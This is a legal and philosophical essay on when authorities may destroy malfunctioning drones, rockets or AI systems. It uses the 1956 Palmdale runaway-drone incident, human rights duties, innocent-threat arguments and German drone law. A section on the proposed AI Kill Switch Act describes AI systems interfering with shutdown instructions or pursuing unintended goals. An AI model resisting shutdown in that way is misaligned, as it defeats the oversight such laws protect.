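# Legal and Ethical Limits on Destroying Malfunctioning Autonomous Systems to Protect the Public

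## The problem and the bodies of law that bear on it

Drones, rockets, driverless vehicles and AI systems all operate for periods without human direction, and any of them can malfunction and endanger people. Authorities can sometimes remove the danger by stopping the machine, but in other cases they can do so only by destroying it. The rules for that decision come from constitutional and human rights law, aviation and drone statutes, rocket launch safety rules, the old doctrine of necessity and, most recently, AI legislation. A 1956 incident over southern California, later known as the Battle of Palmdale, raised most of the difficulties that such decisions involve.

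At 11:34 a.m. on 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an unmanned F6F-5K Hellcat from its test centre at Point Mugu. The aircraft was a Second World War fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, and the Navy meant to destroy it over the Pacific with an experimental missile. Instead it stopped responding to radio commands and climbed in a left turn towards Los Angeles, some fifty miles away. Experts the Los Angeles Times consulted for *'Battle of Palmdale'* (2005) thought that either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft had failed, but nobody established which.

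The Navy had prepared for such an event. *The Battle of Palmdale*, a magazine article published in Pageant the following spring (1957), gives the fullest account of who decided what. It describes an armed escort plane whose pilot had standing instructions to shoot only over water. He fired 200 rounds at the drone, used up his ammunition and missed. The Navy then called the Air Force, which sent two F-89D Scorpion interceptors from a base at Oxnard, five miles from Point Mugu. The Scorpions had no guns, but each carried 104 unguided rockets, meant for use against Soviet bombers, and an automatic radar system to aim and fire them.

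The automatic system failed, so the crews had to aim by eye. According to *The Battle of Palmdale*, by the X-Hunters, the team that found the wreck in 1997, a design fault stopped the rockets from firing while the jets were turning, and the Air Force had removed the ordinary gun sights a month earlier. Pageant gives a different reason for the failure, that the system could not cope with so slow a target.

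The two pilots followed the drone across Los Angeles at 30,000 feet and held their fire until it reached what looked like empty country. According to Pageant, each pilot made ten passes and broke off seven, some because there might be danger below. On the other three, each jet fired salvos of 42, 32 and 30 rockets, according to local newspaper figures cited in *Flightdeck Friday*, a post on the US Naval Institute's blog. The two aircraft fired 208 rockets in total. The pilots claimed one hit and one possible hit, but later accounts report no hits. The drone, a Hellcat, flew on until about two o'clock, ran out of fuel, cut a set of power lines and crashed in open desert east of Palmdale.

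The rockets did far more harm than the drone. The next day's Los Angeles Times, reprinted in Santa Clarita Valley History In Pictures' *208 Rockets Fired at Runaway Plane*, put the three main fires at 75 to 100 acres, 50 to 75 acres and over 300 acres. USNI gives final figures of 100, 150 and 350 acres, or 600 in all, while Pageant cites a fire department figure of 435 acres of watershed. One fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. Fragments went through two houses in Palmdale, struck a school and pierced a car carrying a mother and her seventeen-year-old son, but nobody was hurt. Five days later, according to Cougar News, 175 of the rockets were still missing, and the Air Force warned that a slight jolt might set one off.

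The crews and their controllers considered letting the Hellcat run out of fuel. In hindsight that looks like the wiser choice, since the drone, left to itself, hit only power lines, but they could not have known this. Accounts differ on where the drone was heading when they decided to fire, the fact that matters most in judging that decision. Pageant has it drifting away over near-desert, with only a chance that it might turn back, while the X-Hunters have it already turning back towards Los Angeles. If the X-Hunters are right, the first salvo is fairly easy to defend. The last salvo is not easy to defend on either account, because by then the crews had repeatedly missed with weapons they could not properly aim, and the drone was heading for the town of Palmdale.

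It is also unclear who gave the order. Pageant calls the decision a "calculated risk" and repeats the Air Force's explanation that it was made both in the air and on the ground, but that explanation names nobody. The incident therefore leaves open who may order a machine's destruction, how sure that person must be of the danger, how much else must fail first, and how far officials may expose the people of Newhall and Palmdale to rockets to protect people in Los Angeles.

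### The terms

An autonomous system is a machine or software system that acts for some time without a person directing each action. The Hellcat was built to obey a controller, so it met this definition only after its radio link failed. A malfunction is behaviour that neither the maker nor the operator intended, excluding attacks and deliberate misuse. A drone has not malfunctioned if its owner steers it into a crowd or a hacker takes it over. People on the ground may not be able to tell which of these has happened. If an enemy had been flying the Hellcat, radar would have shown much the same track over Los Angeles.

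Intervention comes in degrees. Disabling a system removes a capability, for instance by cutting an AI model off from the internet. Shutting it down stops its operation reversibly, and destroying it ends it permanently. A company can shut down an AI model without destroying it by halting it and keeping the files. Shutting down an aircraft in flight is nearly the same as destroying it, because once the engine stops the aircraft will come down, and the operator can mostly control only where. Many systems have a kill switch, a built-in means of stopping them on command, but having one does not settle whether an official has the legal power to order its use.

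An uncrewed aircraft has no one aboard, while a pilotless aircraft has no pilot aboard but may still carry passengers, as some air taxis do. The headline of Press' *Pilotless Plane Escapes* (1956), a New Zealand newspaper story from August of that year, was accurate but left out the most important fact for anyone deciding whether to shoot down the Hellcat, which was that no one was aboard.

### Two duties that can collide

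Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, states must not take life arbitrarily (the duty to respect life) and must take reasonable steps against dangers from sources other than the state (the duty to protect life). The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains both duties in its *General comment No. 36*. The comment is an authoritative interpretation, but it does not bind states as the treaty does.

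Under the duty to respect life, officials may use potentially lethal force only where it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The duty to protect life is broader and less strict. It requires states to take measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats", including non-criminal ones, so long as the measures do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. This duty easily covers a runaway machine, since the Committee mentions industrial accidents and wants states to have contingency plans, where necessary, for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks.

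European law has the same structure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the Court's registry, divides the duty to protect into a duty to have proper rules in place and a duty to take practical steps in the particular case. In the Court's cases on criminal violence, the second duty arises once the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life. They must then take the steps reasonably expected of them, but they need not succeed, and the Court assesses them on what they knew at the time.

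A state can usually honour both duties, but they conflict when protecting one group endangers another. If the Air Force had held its fire and the Hellcat had come down on a suburb, the families could have complained that the state failed to protect them. If the fragment that narrowly missed Lilly Willingham as she sat in a Palmdale house had killed her, the state would itself have killed a bystander.

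The European Court would not apply the same test to those two complaints. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), a case about an officer who died in a planned police operation, it held that it judges the duty to protect less strictly than the duty not to use more force than is "absolutely necessary". A government therefore cannot simply act to save the larger number of lives. This difference favours restraint, but it does not settle a case like Palmdale, where nobody chose to kill anyone and the crews wrongly believed that the ground below them was empty. Exposing people to a risk of falling rockets is a different act from shooting down an aircraft with people in it, even if the state can cause a death either way.

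The duties are also hard to separate in the Hellcat case because the drone belonged to the state. The Human Rights Committee treats any foreseeable and preventable lethal harm caused by an act or omission as a deprivation of life. On that reading, a government that launches a drone, loses control of it and lets it fall on a house, killing the people inside, has arguably deprived them of life as well as failed to protect them.

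If nobody is aboard the machine, beneath it or dependent on it, the conflict disappears. Gaggioli (2013) points out in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* that force against an object raises questions about property, private life and the home, not about the right to life. The right to life becomes relevant when destroying the machine endangers people. The Committee holds that states must investigate when potentially lethal force has created a serious risk to life, even if the risk did not materialize. Under that rule, the damage to the car and the two houses in Palmdale would be enough to require an investigation today.

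### Policing and armed conflict

In peacetime, the law treats stopping a dangerous machine as law enforcement, even when the military does it with warplanes like the Scorpions. The Human Rights Committee expressly applies its limits on lethal force to soldiers on law enforcement missions.

Gaggioli's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts the rules for police use of force with the rules for hostilities. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, when milder means have failed or have no prospect of working. Armed forces in a conflict may attack a legitimate target without trying milder means first, provided that they take precautions and keep incidental harm to civilians proportionate. The rules for hostilities allow more accidental deaths than the police rules do and, unlike them, do not require an investigation whenever someone alleges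 a violation of the right to life.

A government cannot choose to apply the law of armed conflict to a runaway drone over one of its cities, even if it would prefer to, because whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact. According to the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), an armed conflict between states exists when one resorts to armed force against another, even without a declaration. An armed conflict within a state requires fighting of a certain intensity against an organised armed group. A navy's own target drone flying over its own country meets neither test, regardless of how many rockets the air force fires at it.

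Human rights law, and with it the police rules, continues to apply during a conflict. Armed forces often have to fight an enemy and keep public order in the same place, and Gaggioli concedes that international law distinguishes poorly between those tasks. Still, a delivery drone that loses its link over a city in a country at war is hard to see as a military target. Police rules probably govern the response, unless there is reason to think the enemy sent the drone.

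Even the looser rules of war require some evidence before anyone fires. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for the destruction of flight MH17, the Malaysian airliner that a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Court concluded that the missile crew's side had taken no measures to verify the target or to safeguard the people aboard. It examined the case as part of an armed conflict and, according to the Ukrainian legal organisation ULAG, found a breach of the law-of-war duty to check that the target was military. If a missile crew in a war zone must verify its target, officials acting in peacetime can hardly have a weaker duty to do so.

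### What each body of law contributes

Constitutional and human rights law sets the outer limit on what a state may do. It determines whether a state may ever knowingly kill innocent people to save others, a question Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on in 2006 in a case about hijacked airliners. It provides much less guidance on which official may give an order, or how.

Aviation and drone statutes specify which agencies may seize, jam or shoot down an aircraft, and under what conditions. An official who acts without this legal authority may be committing an offence, even if the danger is real.

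Rocket safety rules settle most of the decision before launch. Engineers calculate expected casualties, the average number of people a course of action would kill or seriously injure if repeated many times, and set limits beyond which the flight must end. If the rocket exceeds a limit, a flight termination system ends the flight with explosives or by cutting thrust. The pilots over Castaic had to weigh the same risks in minutes, with no agreed limit on the danger to people below.

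Necessity covers cases that legislators did not foresee. In many legal systems, a person who breaks a rule to avert a greater harm has a defence if no milder measure would have worked. Because the defence helps someone who has already acted, it is a poor basis for a standing policy. Courts also differ on whether officials may rely on it at all where the legislature has given them no power to act.

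AI legislation is the newest and least settled of these bodies of law. The laws, orders and bills of 2026, including the AI Kill Switch Act, are about stopping systems that may run in several data centres at once and have no single location to target. Some are binding today and others are only proposals. The bystanders also differ, because they are the people who rely on the system when it stops, and they may be nowhere near the machines that run it.

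## A danger with no attacker behind it

Most thinking about defensive force starts with an attacker who has chosen to endanger others and so has little ground to object to the force needed to stop him. Nobody chose to send the Hellcat towards Los Angeles in 1956. When a fault causes the danger, the case for force has to rest on something other than guilt, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what that could be. Their examples involve people rather than machines, because killing a blameless person who is about to kill you is harder to justify than destroying a machine.

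### Innocent threats

An innocent threat is a person or thing that endangers others without being to blame for it. Robert Nozick gave the standard example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You are at the bottom of a deep well, and someone throws a man down it. He will survive because you will break his fall, but the impact will kill you unless you first destroy him with a ray gun. Nozick asked whether you may fire but left the question open.

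*Self-Defense* (Thomson, 1991) argues that you may defend yourself in such cases. Thomson begins with a villain who drives a truck at you across a meadow. You have an anti-tank gun, and if nothing milder will stop him, you may blow up the truck with him in it. In her second case, the driver is not at fault, because someone has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In her third, the person endangering you is not acting at all. A villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above your house, where he was eating a picnic, and he will crush you to death unless you shift your awning, which will send him down onto the road instead. She thinks you may defend yourself in all three cases. She also thinks it doesn't matter whether a villain or a gust of wind set the man falling, so her argument extends to pure accidents.

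Her reasoning about the falling man runs in four steps:

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If you do not kill him, he will kill you.
3. If he kills you, he will violate your right.
4. He therefore has no right, in these circumstances, that you not kill him.

The second step needs some defence because the man only falls, but Thomson notes that we would say a piano killed the person it landed on. The third step is more contentious. Thomson argues that violating a right requires neither fault nor agency. The drugged driver, for example, is blameless but still has no right to run you over. She concedes that anyone who insists on agency should conclude that killing the falling man is wrong, though excusable. She also holds that a third party may generally do for you what you may do for yourself, which matters here because officials are nearly always third parties.

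Michael Otsuka rejected her conclusion in his 1994 paper *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense*. *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013) restates his argument, which places one innocent person in three positions. In the first, the person is lying beside the track of a runaway trolley, and you can save yourself only with a grenade that will destroy the trolley and kill the person too. Otsuka thinks you may not throw it. In the second, the person is inside the trolley. Otsuka thinks you still may not throw the grenade, because a change of location should make no moral difference. In the third, there is no trolley, and the person's own body is hurtling towards you. If you may not destroy a trolley with someone trapped in it, Otsuka does not see how you could vaporise a falling man. In his view, someone who bears no responsibility for the threat he poses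 keeps the same protection as a bystander.

If killing the falling man is equivalent to killing a bystander, a reader who is sure that you may kill the falling man could infer that you may also kill the bystander. Otsuka considers this reversal of the argument in a later book, but Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003) objects that he does not answer its strongest version, since intuitions may vary with why an aggressor is not responsible.

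Helen Frowe rejects the equivalence between killing a threat and killing a bystander. She objects that killing a bystander to save yourself uses him, whereas killing a threat only removes him, and that using people is worse. McMahan (2018) sets out this objection in *Nonresponsible Killers* and replies that the argument works without bystanders in Frowe's sense. Suppose a walker on a narrow bridge blocks your only escape from a murderer. Shaking her off the bridge would remove her without using her, and Frowe agrees that you may not do it to save one life. This answers her objection about using people, but she also thinks it matters morally whether someone is about to kill you or is merely in your way.

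McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, gives the account closest to mechanical failure. A careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control in freak circumstances and veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she may kill him if she has no other way to survive. The driver is not culpable, but he chose to drive knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others, and it is fairer that he be harmed than that she be. By contrast, a man about to use his phone, which a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, is not liable to be killed, because using a phone is not a risky activity and he could not have foreseen the danger. McMahan admits that the moral difference between driver and pedestrian is slight, and that most people have only weak intuitions about the case.

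### When the threat is a machine

A falling drone raises none of this. Thomson has to show that the falling man has no right that you not kill him, but a drone never had such a right. Otsuka's prohibition protects the person in or beside the trolley, not the trolley itself. McMahan remarks that a falling boulder may harm you but cannot wrong you, and nobody has to show that a boulder is liable before breaking it up. The drone's owner does have rights in it. But if McMahan's careful driver can forfeit his life by setting a car in motion, a careful operator can hardly object to losing a drone. Even readers who think McMahan is too hard on the driver can accept the loss of a drone.

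The two sides mostly agree about the danger to bystanders. In Thomson's version of Otsuka's first case, you can stop a runaway trolley only with an anti-tank gun, and someone is standing next to the track. Thomson and Otsuka disagree about the falling man, but both think you may not blow up a machine to save yourself if doing so will kill one innocent person nearby. McMahan has been less sure that killing as a side effect is as clearly wrong here as driving over someone to escape a flood, and his doubt led Otsuka to look for a better example.

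Officials rarely face such a simple choice. Their decisions may save many people, and Thomson accepts that a third party may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. But she denies that saving more lives justifies every means, and she leaves the explanation for another occasion. The harms are also uncertain, and she leaves open what you may do when an aggressor will only probably hurt you. Neither the Hellcat nor the rockets fired at it were certain to kill anyone. The argument about innocent threats therefore establishes that the lives of people below count against firing and the machine's survival does not, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. If a faulty machine has passengers, they are in the position of Otsuka's person inside the trolley, and the whole dispute about innocent threats applies to them.

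Some philosophers would dispute that every machine lacks moral standing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a 2014 guest post on The Volokh Conspiracy by the American legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo, is more guarded. It says that the law treats robots as property but might need to revisit that status if robots became conscious or could convincingly simulate consciousness. If that happened, a malfunctioning AI model might be an innocent threat in the full sense, and Thomson's and Otsuka's arguments would again give opposite answers about it. The objection would be strongest against permanent deletion. A shutdown can be reversed, so even someone who takes AI welfare seriously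 could accept one as a precaution, much as we accept restraining a delirious person.

### Which legal triggers cover a malfunction

Moral permission to destroy a dangerous machine does not give an official the legal power to do so. A statute that authorises force only against attacks does not authorise its use against a machine that has malfunctioned.

Germany's 2026 provision on drones, § 15a of the Aviation Security Act, is ambiguous about whether it covers a drone with no attacker behind it. In the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the section lets the armed forces use weapons or other means against uncrewed aircraft to prevent a "besonders schwerer Unglücksfall" (a particularly grave accident). That wording doesn't require a hostile pilot. But the explanatory memorandum describes a narrower power.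 The forces may act when circumstances indicate that a drone "eingesetzt werden soll" (is to be used) against human life or a critical installation, and force is the only means of averting the danger. All the memorandum's examples are attacks on targets such as a crowd, a gas terminal or a transport hub.

The narrower phrase closely follows § 14(3) of the same act, which allowed the forces to shoot down an aircraft that "is to be used to destroy human lives." The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared that provision void. The government reused the old test in its explanation but left it out of the new section. The omission matters for malfunctions because nobody is using a drone that has merely lost its link.

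§ 15a is probably best read as covering faults. Courts consult a memorandum when they interpret a statute, but it is not part of the statute. The term "grave accident" comes from a constitutional provision that also deals with natural disasters, which have no culprit, and the Federal Constitutional Court held that the term includes events that will in all probability end in disaster. However, § 1 of the act states that its purpose is to protect against attacks on aviation security, and a court could rely on that to limit § 15a as the memorandum does. The scale of the danger may be the bigger obstacle in practice. The Constitutional Court requires an event of catastrophic dimensions, and a parcel drone about to drop onto a pavement falls far short of that, whatever the cause.

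In the United States, section 124n of title 6 of the US Code lets the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice act against a drone that poses a "credible threat" to the safety or security of a protected facility or asset. The two departments define that term in consultation with the Department of Transportation. A drone with a dead radio that is heading for a protected building threatens the building's safety even if no one intended harm, so this wording covers a pure malfunction more clearly than the German memorandum does. However, the section protects only designated facilities and assets, and an ordinary suburb under the path of a runaway aircraft may not qualify.

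The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, addresses malfunction most directly. Among other triggers, it would let the government order a shutdown when conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A software fault would qualify, without proof that the system had a goal of its own. The phrase may also cover some deliberate misuse, since an operator could intend a harm that the developer did not. But the bill would apply only to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, which excludes the software in most drones.

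Under this trigger, the government would have to determine that an incident "has occurred", so it could not order a shutdown until people had died or the money was gone. Lieu partly closes this gap by including other kinds of incident that require no damage, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a "loss-of-control scenario" in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Those definitions fit an AI system that evades control. They fit an obedient system with a dangerous bug less well, because it may be pursuing only the intended goal, but doing so badly. An example is a system that has begun to miscalculate drug doses in hospitals but has not yet killed ten patients.

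### A machine cannot show that it is harmless

The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling is mainly about passengers, but one part deals with aircraft that have only attackers aboard. The court accepted that officials might misread the situation. If their suspicion is wrong, however, the people in control can respond to a threat of force or a warning shot by turning away or landing, and so "easily show that they do not pose any danger". If they fly on, the court holds them responsible for any doubt that remains.

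This argument rests partly on evidence and partly on fairness, and a malfunction undermines both. A pilot who ignores a warning shot gives some evidence of his intent, but a drone with a broken receiver cannot respond to the shot, so its failure to respond is no evidence of hostile intent. It also makes no sense to hold the drone responsible for failing to dispel suspicion.

The loss of this argument hardly matters for the machine itself. The judges thought it obvious that force against an unmanned aircraft raises no problem of human dignity, and if officials shoot down a harmless drone by mistake, the only direct loss is the drone. But the people underneath did nothing to create the doubt and cannot resolve it, so it is unfair to make them bear it. Officials who want to fire over houses therefore need positive evidence of where the machine is going and what it carries, and its failure to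 respond is not enough.

The German government has already dropped the warning stage for drones. Under § 15(1) of the act, the forces must monitor an aircraft and try to warn and divert it before they take stronger measures. According to the memorandum, this rule does not apply to § 15a, although the general requirement of proportionality does. Dropping the warning is sensible for a machine that cannot respond to one, but it also removes a pause in which the operator, who is often the only person who knows what has gone wrong, might have telephoned to explain.

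On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost its control link to an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan. The aircraft flew on towards the border with Tajikistan, and an F-15E fighter fired a missile that destroyed its engine. The crew on the ground then regained the link and steered the Reaper into a mountain. Because it was firing on its own drone, the Air Force knew whose aircraft it was and what had failed. It also knew that the land below was remote. The Air Force said it fired to keep the drone from leaving Afghan airspace, so the incident is weak evidence of what a danger to the public would justify. It does show that a lost link can come back, although in this case it came back only after the missile had made a safe recovery impossible.

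When a drone strays across a border, by contrast, the state that has to decide whether to destroy it may know almost nothing about it. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in Estonia. Estonian security officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted from a target in Russia. The next month about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus attributed the incursion to jamming, while the Polish government treated it as deliberate. A jammed drone has not strictly malfunctioned, but it may enter a country without anyone intending it to, and officials there may be unable to tell it from a faulty drone or an attacking one.

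German law avoids having to distinguish malfunctions from attacks when the drone is military. The German government argues in its memorandum that an incursion by a foreign state's military drones violates German sovereignty, and that the armed forces may shoot them down as an act of defence, without relying on the accident provisions. It cites the September 2025 incursions as evidence that military countermeasures are regularly the only effective ones. On this view, the armed forces may shoot down a friendly state's drone that has wandered off course just as they may a hostile one. That is easy to accept for the drone itself, but calling the operation defence does not by itself loosen the state's duties to the people below, which should be the same for a stray military drone as for a civilian one that has failed.

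### Private persons

A person in the path of a runaway machine has no time to wait for a ministry to act. Under German law, what she may do to protect herself depends on whether there is an attacker. If someone deliberately steers a drone at her, the law of self-defence applies, and she may do what is necessary to stop the attack, generally without weighing the damage she causes against the harm she avoids. A malfunction does not count as an attack, because an attack requires human conduct, so she must rely on the Civil Code's rules of necessity, which do require her to weigh the two.

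Section 228 of the German Civil Code allows a person to damage or destroy someone else's property to avert a danger that comes from it, if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. The person owes compensation only if they were to blame for the danger. Section 904 allows damage to property that is not the source of the danger if the danger is present, the interference is necessary, and the threatened harm is disproportionately large compared with the damage to the owner. The owner can then claim compensation.

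Suppose a faulty delivery robot is rolling towards a parked car. Under § 228 of the German Civil Code, a passer-by may push it into a canal even if the robot is worth somewhat more than the car. If she can stop it only by ramming it with a neighbour's van, § 904 applies, and she may not wreck the van to save a car of similar value. If the robot is rolling towards a child, both sections allow her to act, but she must pay the neighbour for any damage to the van. The Code protects uninvolved property more than property that is the source of the danger, much as the philosophers do with people. Neither section permits her to injure a bystander.

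American common law relies on a broader standard of reasonableness. *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) treats a physical attack by a robot as the easy case, since people may use force to protect themselves, and focuses mostly on trespass and spying. Their earlier summary on The Volokh Conspiracy explains that force which would be unreasonable against a human being will often be reasonable against a robot, because the robot is property. When only property is in danger, the test is largely whether the defender caused or risked more harm than the threatened property is worth, with some allowance for hasty decisions. Risk to bystanders also counts heavily, so shooting at a drone in a city is unlikely to be reasonable unless the drone endangers a person or perhaps some uniquely valuable object.

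Others read the law more narrowly. Ryan Calo, a robotics law scholar quoted in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, says tort law generally discourages self-help. He says someone who destroys a drone would probably need to show a physical threat to a person or perhaps to property. The two views lead to the same result for a malfunctioning machine on a collision course and differ mainly over drones that trespass or spy.

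The later court cases have also been about trespass and spying. In *Joe v. McBay* (2015), a small claims court in California held that a man had acted unreasonably in having his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, whether or not it was over the man's land. Froomkin thinks the location should have mattered. In Kentucky in 2015, William Merideth shot down a drone that he said was hovering over his property. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges, and in 2017 a federal court dismissed the owner's civil suit for lack of jurisdiction. Neither drone was out of control, so the cases offer little guidance on a real emergency, except that judges may disagree about what is reasonable.

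Mistakes are likely, because most people cannot tell what a machine is about to do. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), a paper on how robots should move around people, identifies the "non-expert non-user" as the person most likely to feel threatened, since she may not know what the robot can do. Froomkin and Colangelo expect the law to excuse many such errors, because it protects people who act on a reasonable appearance of danger, and they worry that some people will destroy harmless machines as a result. Their remedies include a ban on weaponised robots, a public registry, and markings, lights and radio tags that indicate what a robot can do. These would help a bystander recognise a camera drone or trace its owner, but she could not tell from a description of a machine's abilities that it had stopped obeying its operator.

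## Who may order an aircraft or drone destroyed

Soldiers and police officers generally need authority before bringing down an aircraft, unlike a private person who pushes a runaway robot into a canal and answers for it afterwards. Countries disagree about who should hold that authority. In Germany the whole cabinet may have to decide, while in the United States a trained local police officer may now be able to. Both countries have changed their laws since December 2025 and moved decisions about drones to lower-ranking decision-makers.

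### The German bar on using the armed forces at home

Article 87a(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets the government deploy the armed forces only for defence or where the Basic Law expressly permits it. The main exception for dangers in the air is Article 35, which lets soldiers help the police in natural disasters and "particularly grave accidents". The legislators who wrote it in the 1960s were thinking of the 1962 floods in northern Germany, not of aircraft.

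Under Article 35, if a disaster affects only one of Germany's federal states (a Land, plural Länder), that Land may ask for the armed forces. If it endangers more than one, the federal government may deploy them.

These limits apply only to a "deployment", which excludes much of what fighter pilots do in peacetime. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that the air force may, as ordinary assistance between authorities, help a civil pilot who has lost his bearings because of a technical fault or illness, and may fly up to find out whether he needs help. This becomes a deployment once the armed forces use force, or use their aircraft to threaten or intimidate. An air force crew can therefore guide a faulty aircraft home without a special decision, but needs one before firing a warning shot.

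### Military weapons in a catastrophe

The 2012 decision settled a dispute between the court's two panels, called senates. In 2006 the First Senate struck down the power to shoot down hijacked airliners. In the same judgment, it held that soldiers acting under Article 35 could use only weapons that the police might have, which ruled out a fighter jet's guns and missiles. The Second Senate disagreed when it heard a challenge by Bavaria and Hesse to the rest of the Aviation Security Act. One senate cannot depart from the other's ruling on its own, so the question went to the plenary, in which both sit together.

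The plenary agreed with the Second Senate that Article 35 does not rule out military weapons. The article provides for the forces to support the police but does not specify what equipment they may bring. Article 87a(4), which covers armed insurgency, also provides for support to the police, and lawyers accept that soldiers may use military weapons under it against insurgents who have such weapons themselves. The judges added that Article 35 is meant to let the state counter a danger effectively. They found the records of the 1960s debates too contradictory to prove that the legislators had wanted a narrower rule.

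Having allowed military weapons, the court restricted the occasions for using them:

- The event must be on a catastrophic scale. It is not enough that the police of a Land cannot cope.
- The accident must already be under way, and catastrophic harm must in all probability follow soon. The forces may not deploy earlier as a precaution, but they need not wait until the harm is done.
- The deployment must be a last resort, and so must the use of military weapons within it.

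The second condition makes the choice of decision-maker more important. The forces may not act until the catastrophe is under way, so the decision-maker has only the remaining time to decide, which may be a few minutes for a small drone near its target.

### Why the cabinet has to decide

When a disaster endangers more than one German state, Article 35(3) of the Basic Law gives the power to deploy the armed forces to "the Federal Government", which Article 62 defines as the chancellor and the ministers. The plenary of the Federal Constitutional Court held that they must decide together, even in an emergency, and cannot delegate the decision to one member.

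The court gave two main reasons. First, a body generally may not give away a power that the constitution assigns to it, because it does not own that power as a person owns a right. Second, where the Basic Law allows someone else to act in urgent cases, it includes a provision for this, as in its rules on searching homes. Article 35(3) has no such provision, so parliament cannot add one by ordinary statute. The defence minister's command of the armed forces does not change this, because commanding soldiers is different from deciding to use them inside the country.

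In March 2013 the Second Senate applied this to the Aviation Security Act. It struck down the defence minister's power to take urgent decisions when a danger affected several Länder. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the ruling, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the court left the other provisions under review in force. These included the powers to divert an aircraft, force it to land, threaten it with weapons and fire warning shots. The regional track also remained in force, and a single minister could still decide under it.

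### The 2026 amendment

Until 2026, the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in for him, decided on a Land's request for help on the regional track in consultation with the interior minister. Under the amended § 13(2) of the act, the Ministry of Defence now decides at the request of the affected Land and must inform the Ministry of the Interior without delay.

The core of the reform is the change from "minister" to "ministry", which lets officials and officers exercise a power previously reserved to the minister in person. In the memorandum to its bill, the federal government (Bundesregierung) says that the old procedure took too long for drones and that the ministry will now decide along the military chain of command. It gives the Inspector of the Air Force, that service's most senior officer, as an example of someone who could receive delegated powers.

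The government argues that Article 35(2), unlike Article 35(3), does not specify which federal body decides. This is partly persuasive, since the 2012 ruling on the cabinet depended on the words "the Federal Government", which do not appear in Article 35(2). But the memorandum cites the 2013 decision to support delegating powers over individual measures, such as an order to divert an aircraft, and elsewhere it states that the ministry may also delegate the decision to deploy the forces. Delegating the deployment decision is a larger step, and the new § 13(2) sets no minimum rank for the person who makes it. A court might accept delegation to a general in an operations centre but not to a lieutenant beside a launcher.

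The second part of the reform, § 15a, authorizes the use of weapons, including jammers, but whether it covers mere malfunctions is debatable. The armed forces may also lend detection and interception equipment to the police as ordinary assistance, which requires none of the special decisions.

Delegation shortens only the federal half of the procedure. The Land must still make a request, and § 13(2) does not specify who makes it or how quickly. If the Land's interior ministry takes twenty minutes to make the request, the response will be slow even if an air force general can approve it in one minute. The government can save time by preparing, though this does not change who must give the order. According to the memorandum, the forces already keep staff and equipment ready at some large events, such as the summits at Heiligendamm and Elmau.

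### When a drone crosses from one Land to another

The amendment did not change § 13(3), which covers inter-regional cases, because only a change to the Basic Law could take the decision in those cases away from the cabinet. Authority over the same drone can therefore rest with a duty officer or with the chancellor and all the ministers, depending on where the drone poses a danger.

Leipzig/Halle airport, for example, is in Saxony, near the border with Saxony-Anhalt. Suppose a large drone with a failed control link is circling over the airport's fuel store, and the police have nothing that can stop it. If a catastrophe threatens only there, Saxony can ask for help and an officer with delegated authority can approve it. If the drone drifts towards a chemical works across the border, two Länder are in danger and the cabinet must decide. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers five kilometres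 in three minutes, which is too little time for a cabinet to meet.

One way to soften this would be to consider where the catastrophe threatens rather than the drone's route. A drone that starts in Saxony-Anhalt and is about to hit one target in Saxony would then endanger only Saxony, even though it has crossed a border. This reading fits the purpose of the regional track and would help with an attack whose target is known, but it helps much less with a malfunction. A drone that has lost its link may have no destination, so the area in danger is everywhere it could reach before its battery or fuel runs out. Near a border, that area will often include two Länder. The argument that the cabinet has to decide is therefore stronger when the drone is less predictable.

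The decision-maker also changes if the drone turns out to belong to a foreign military, because the government treats shooting it down as defence and Article 35 no longer applies. Under § 15a(3), the Federal Police must immediately pass on any concrete evidence of such a case, and the armed forces then judge for themselves whether they may act. If the event is not catastrophic, however, the police remain responsible, whatever the drone's route. An officer tracking a drone on a screen must therefore establish several facts before knowing whom to call, and the screen may not show any of them.

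### Objections to the amendment

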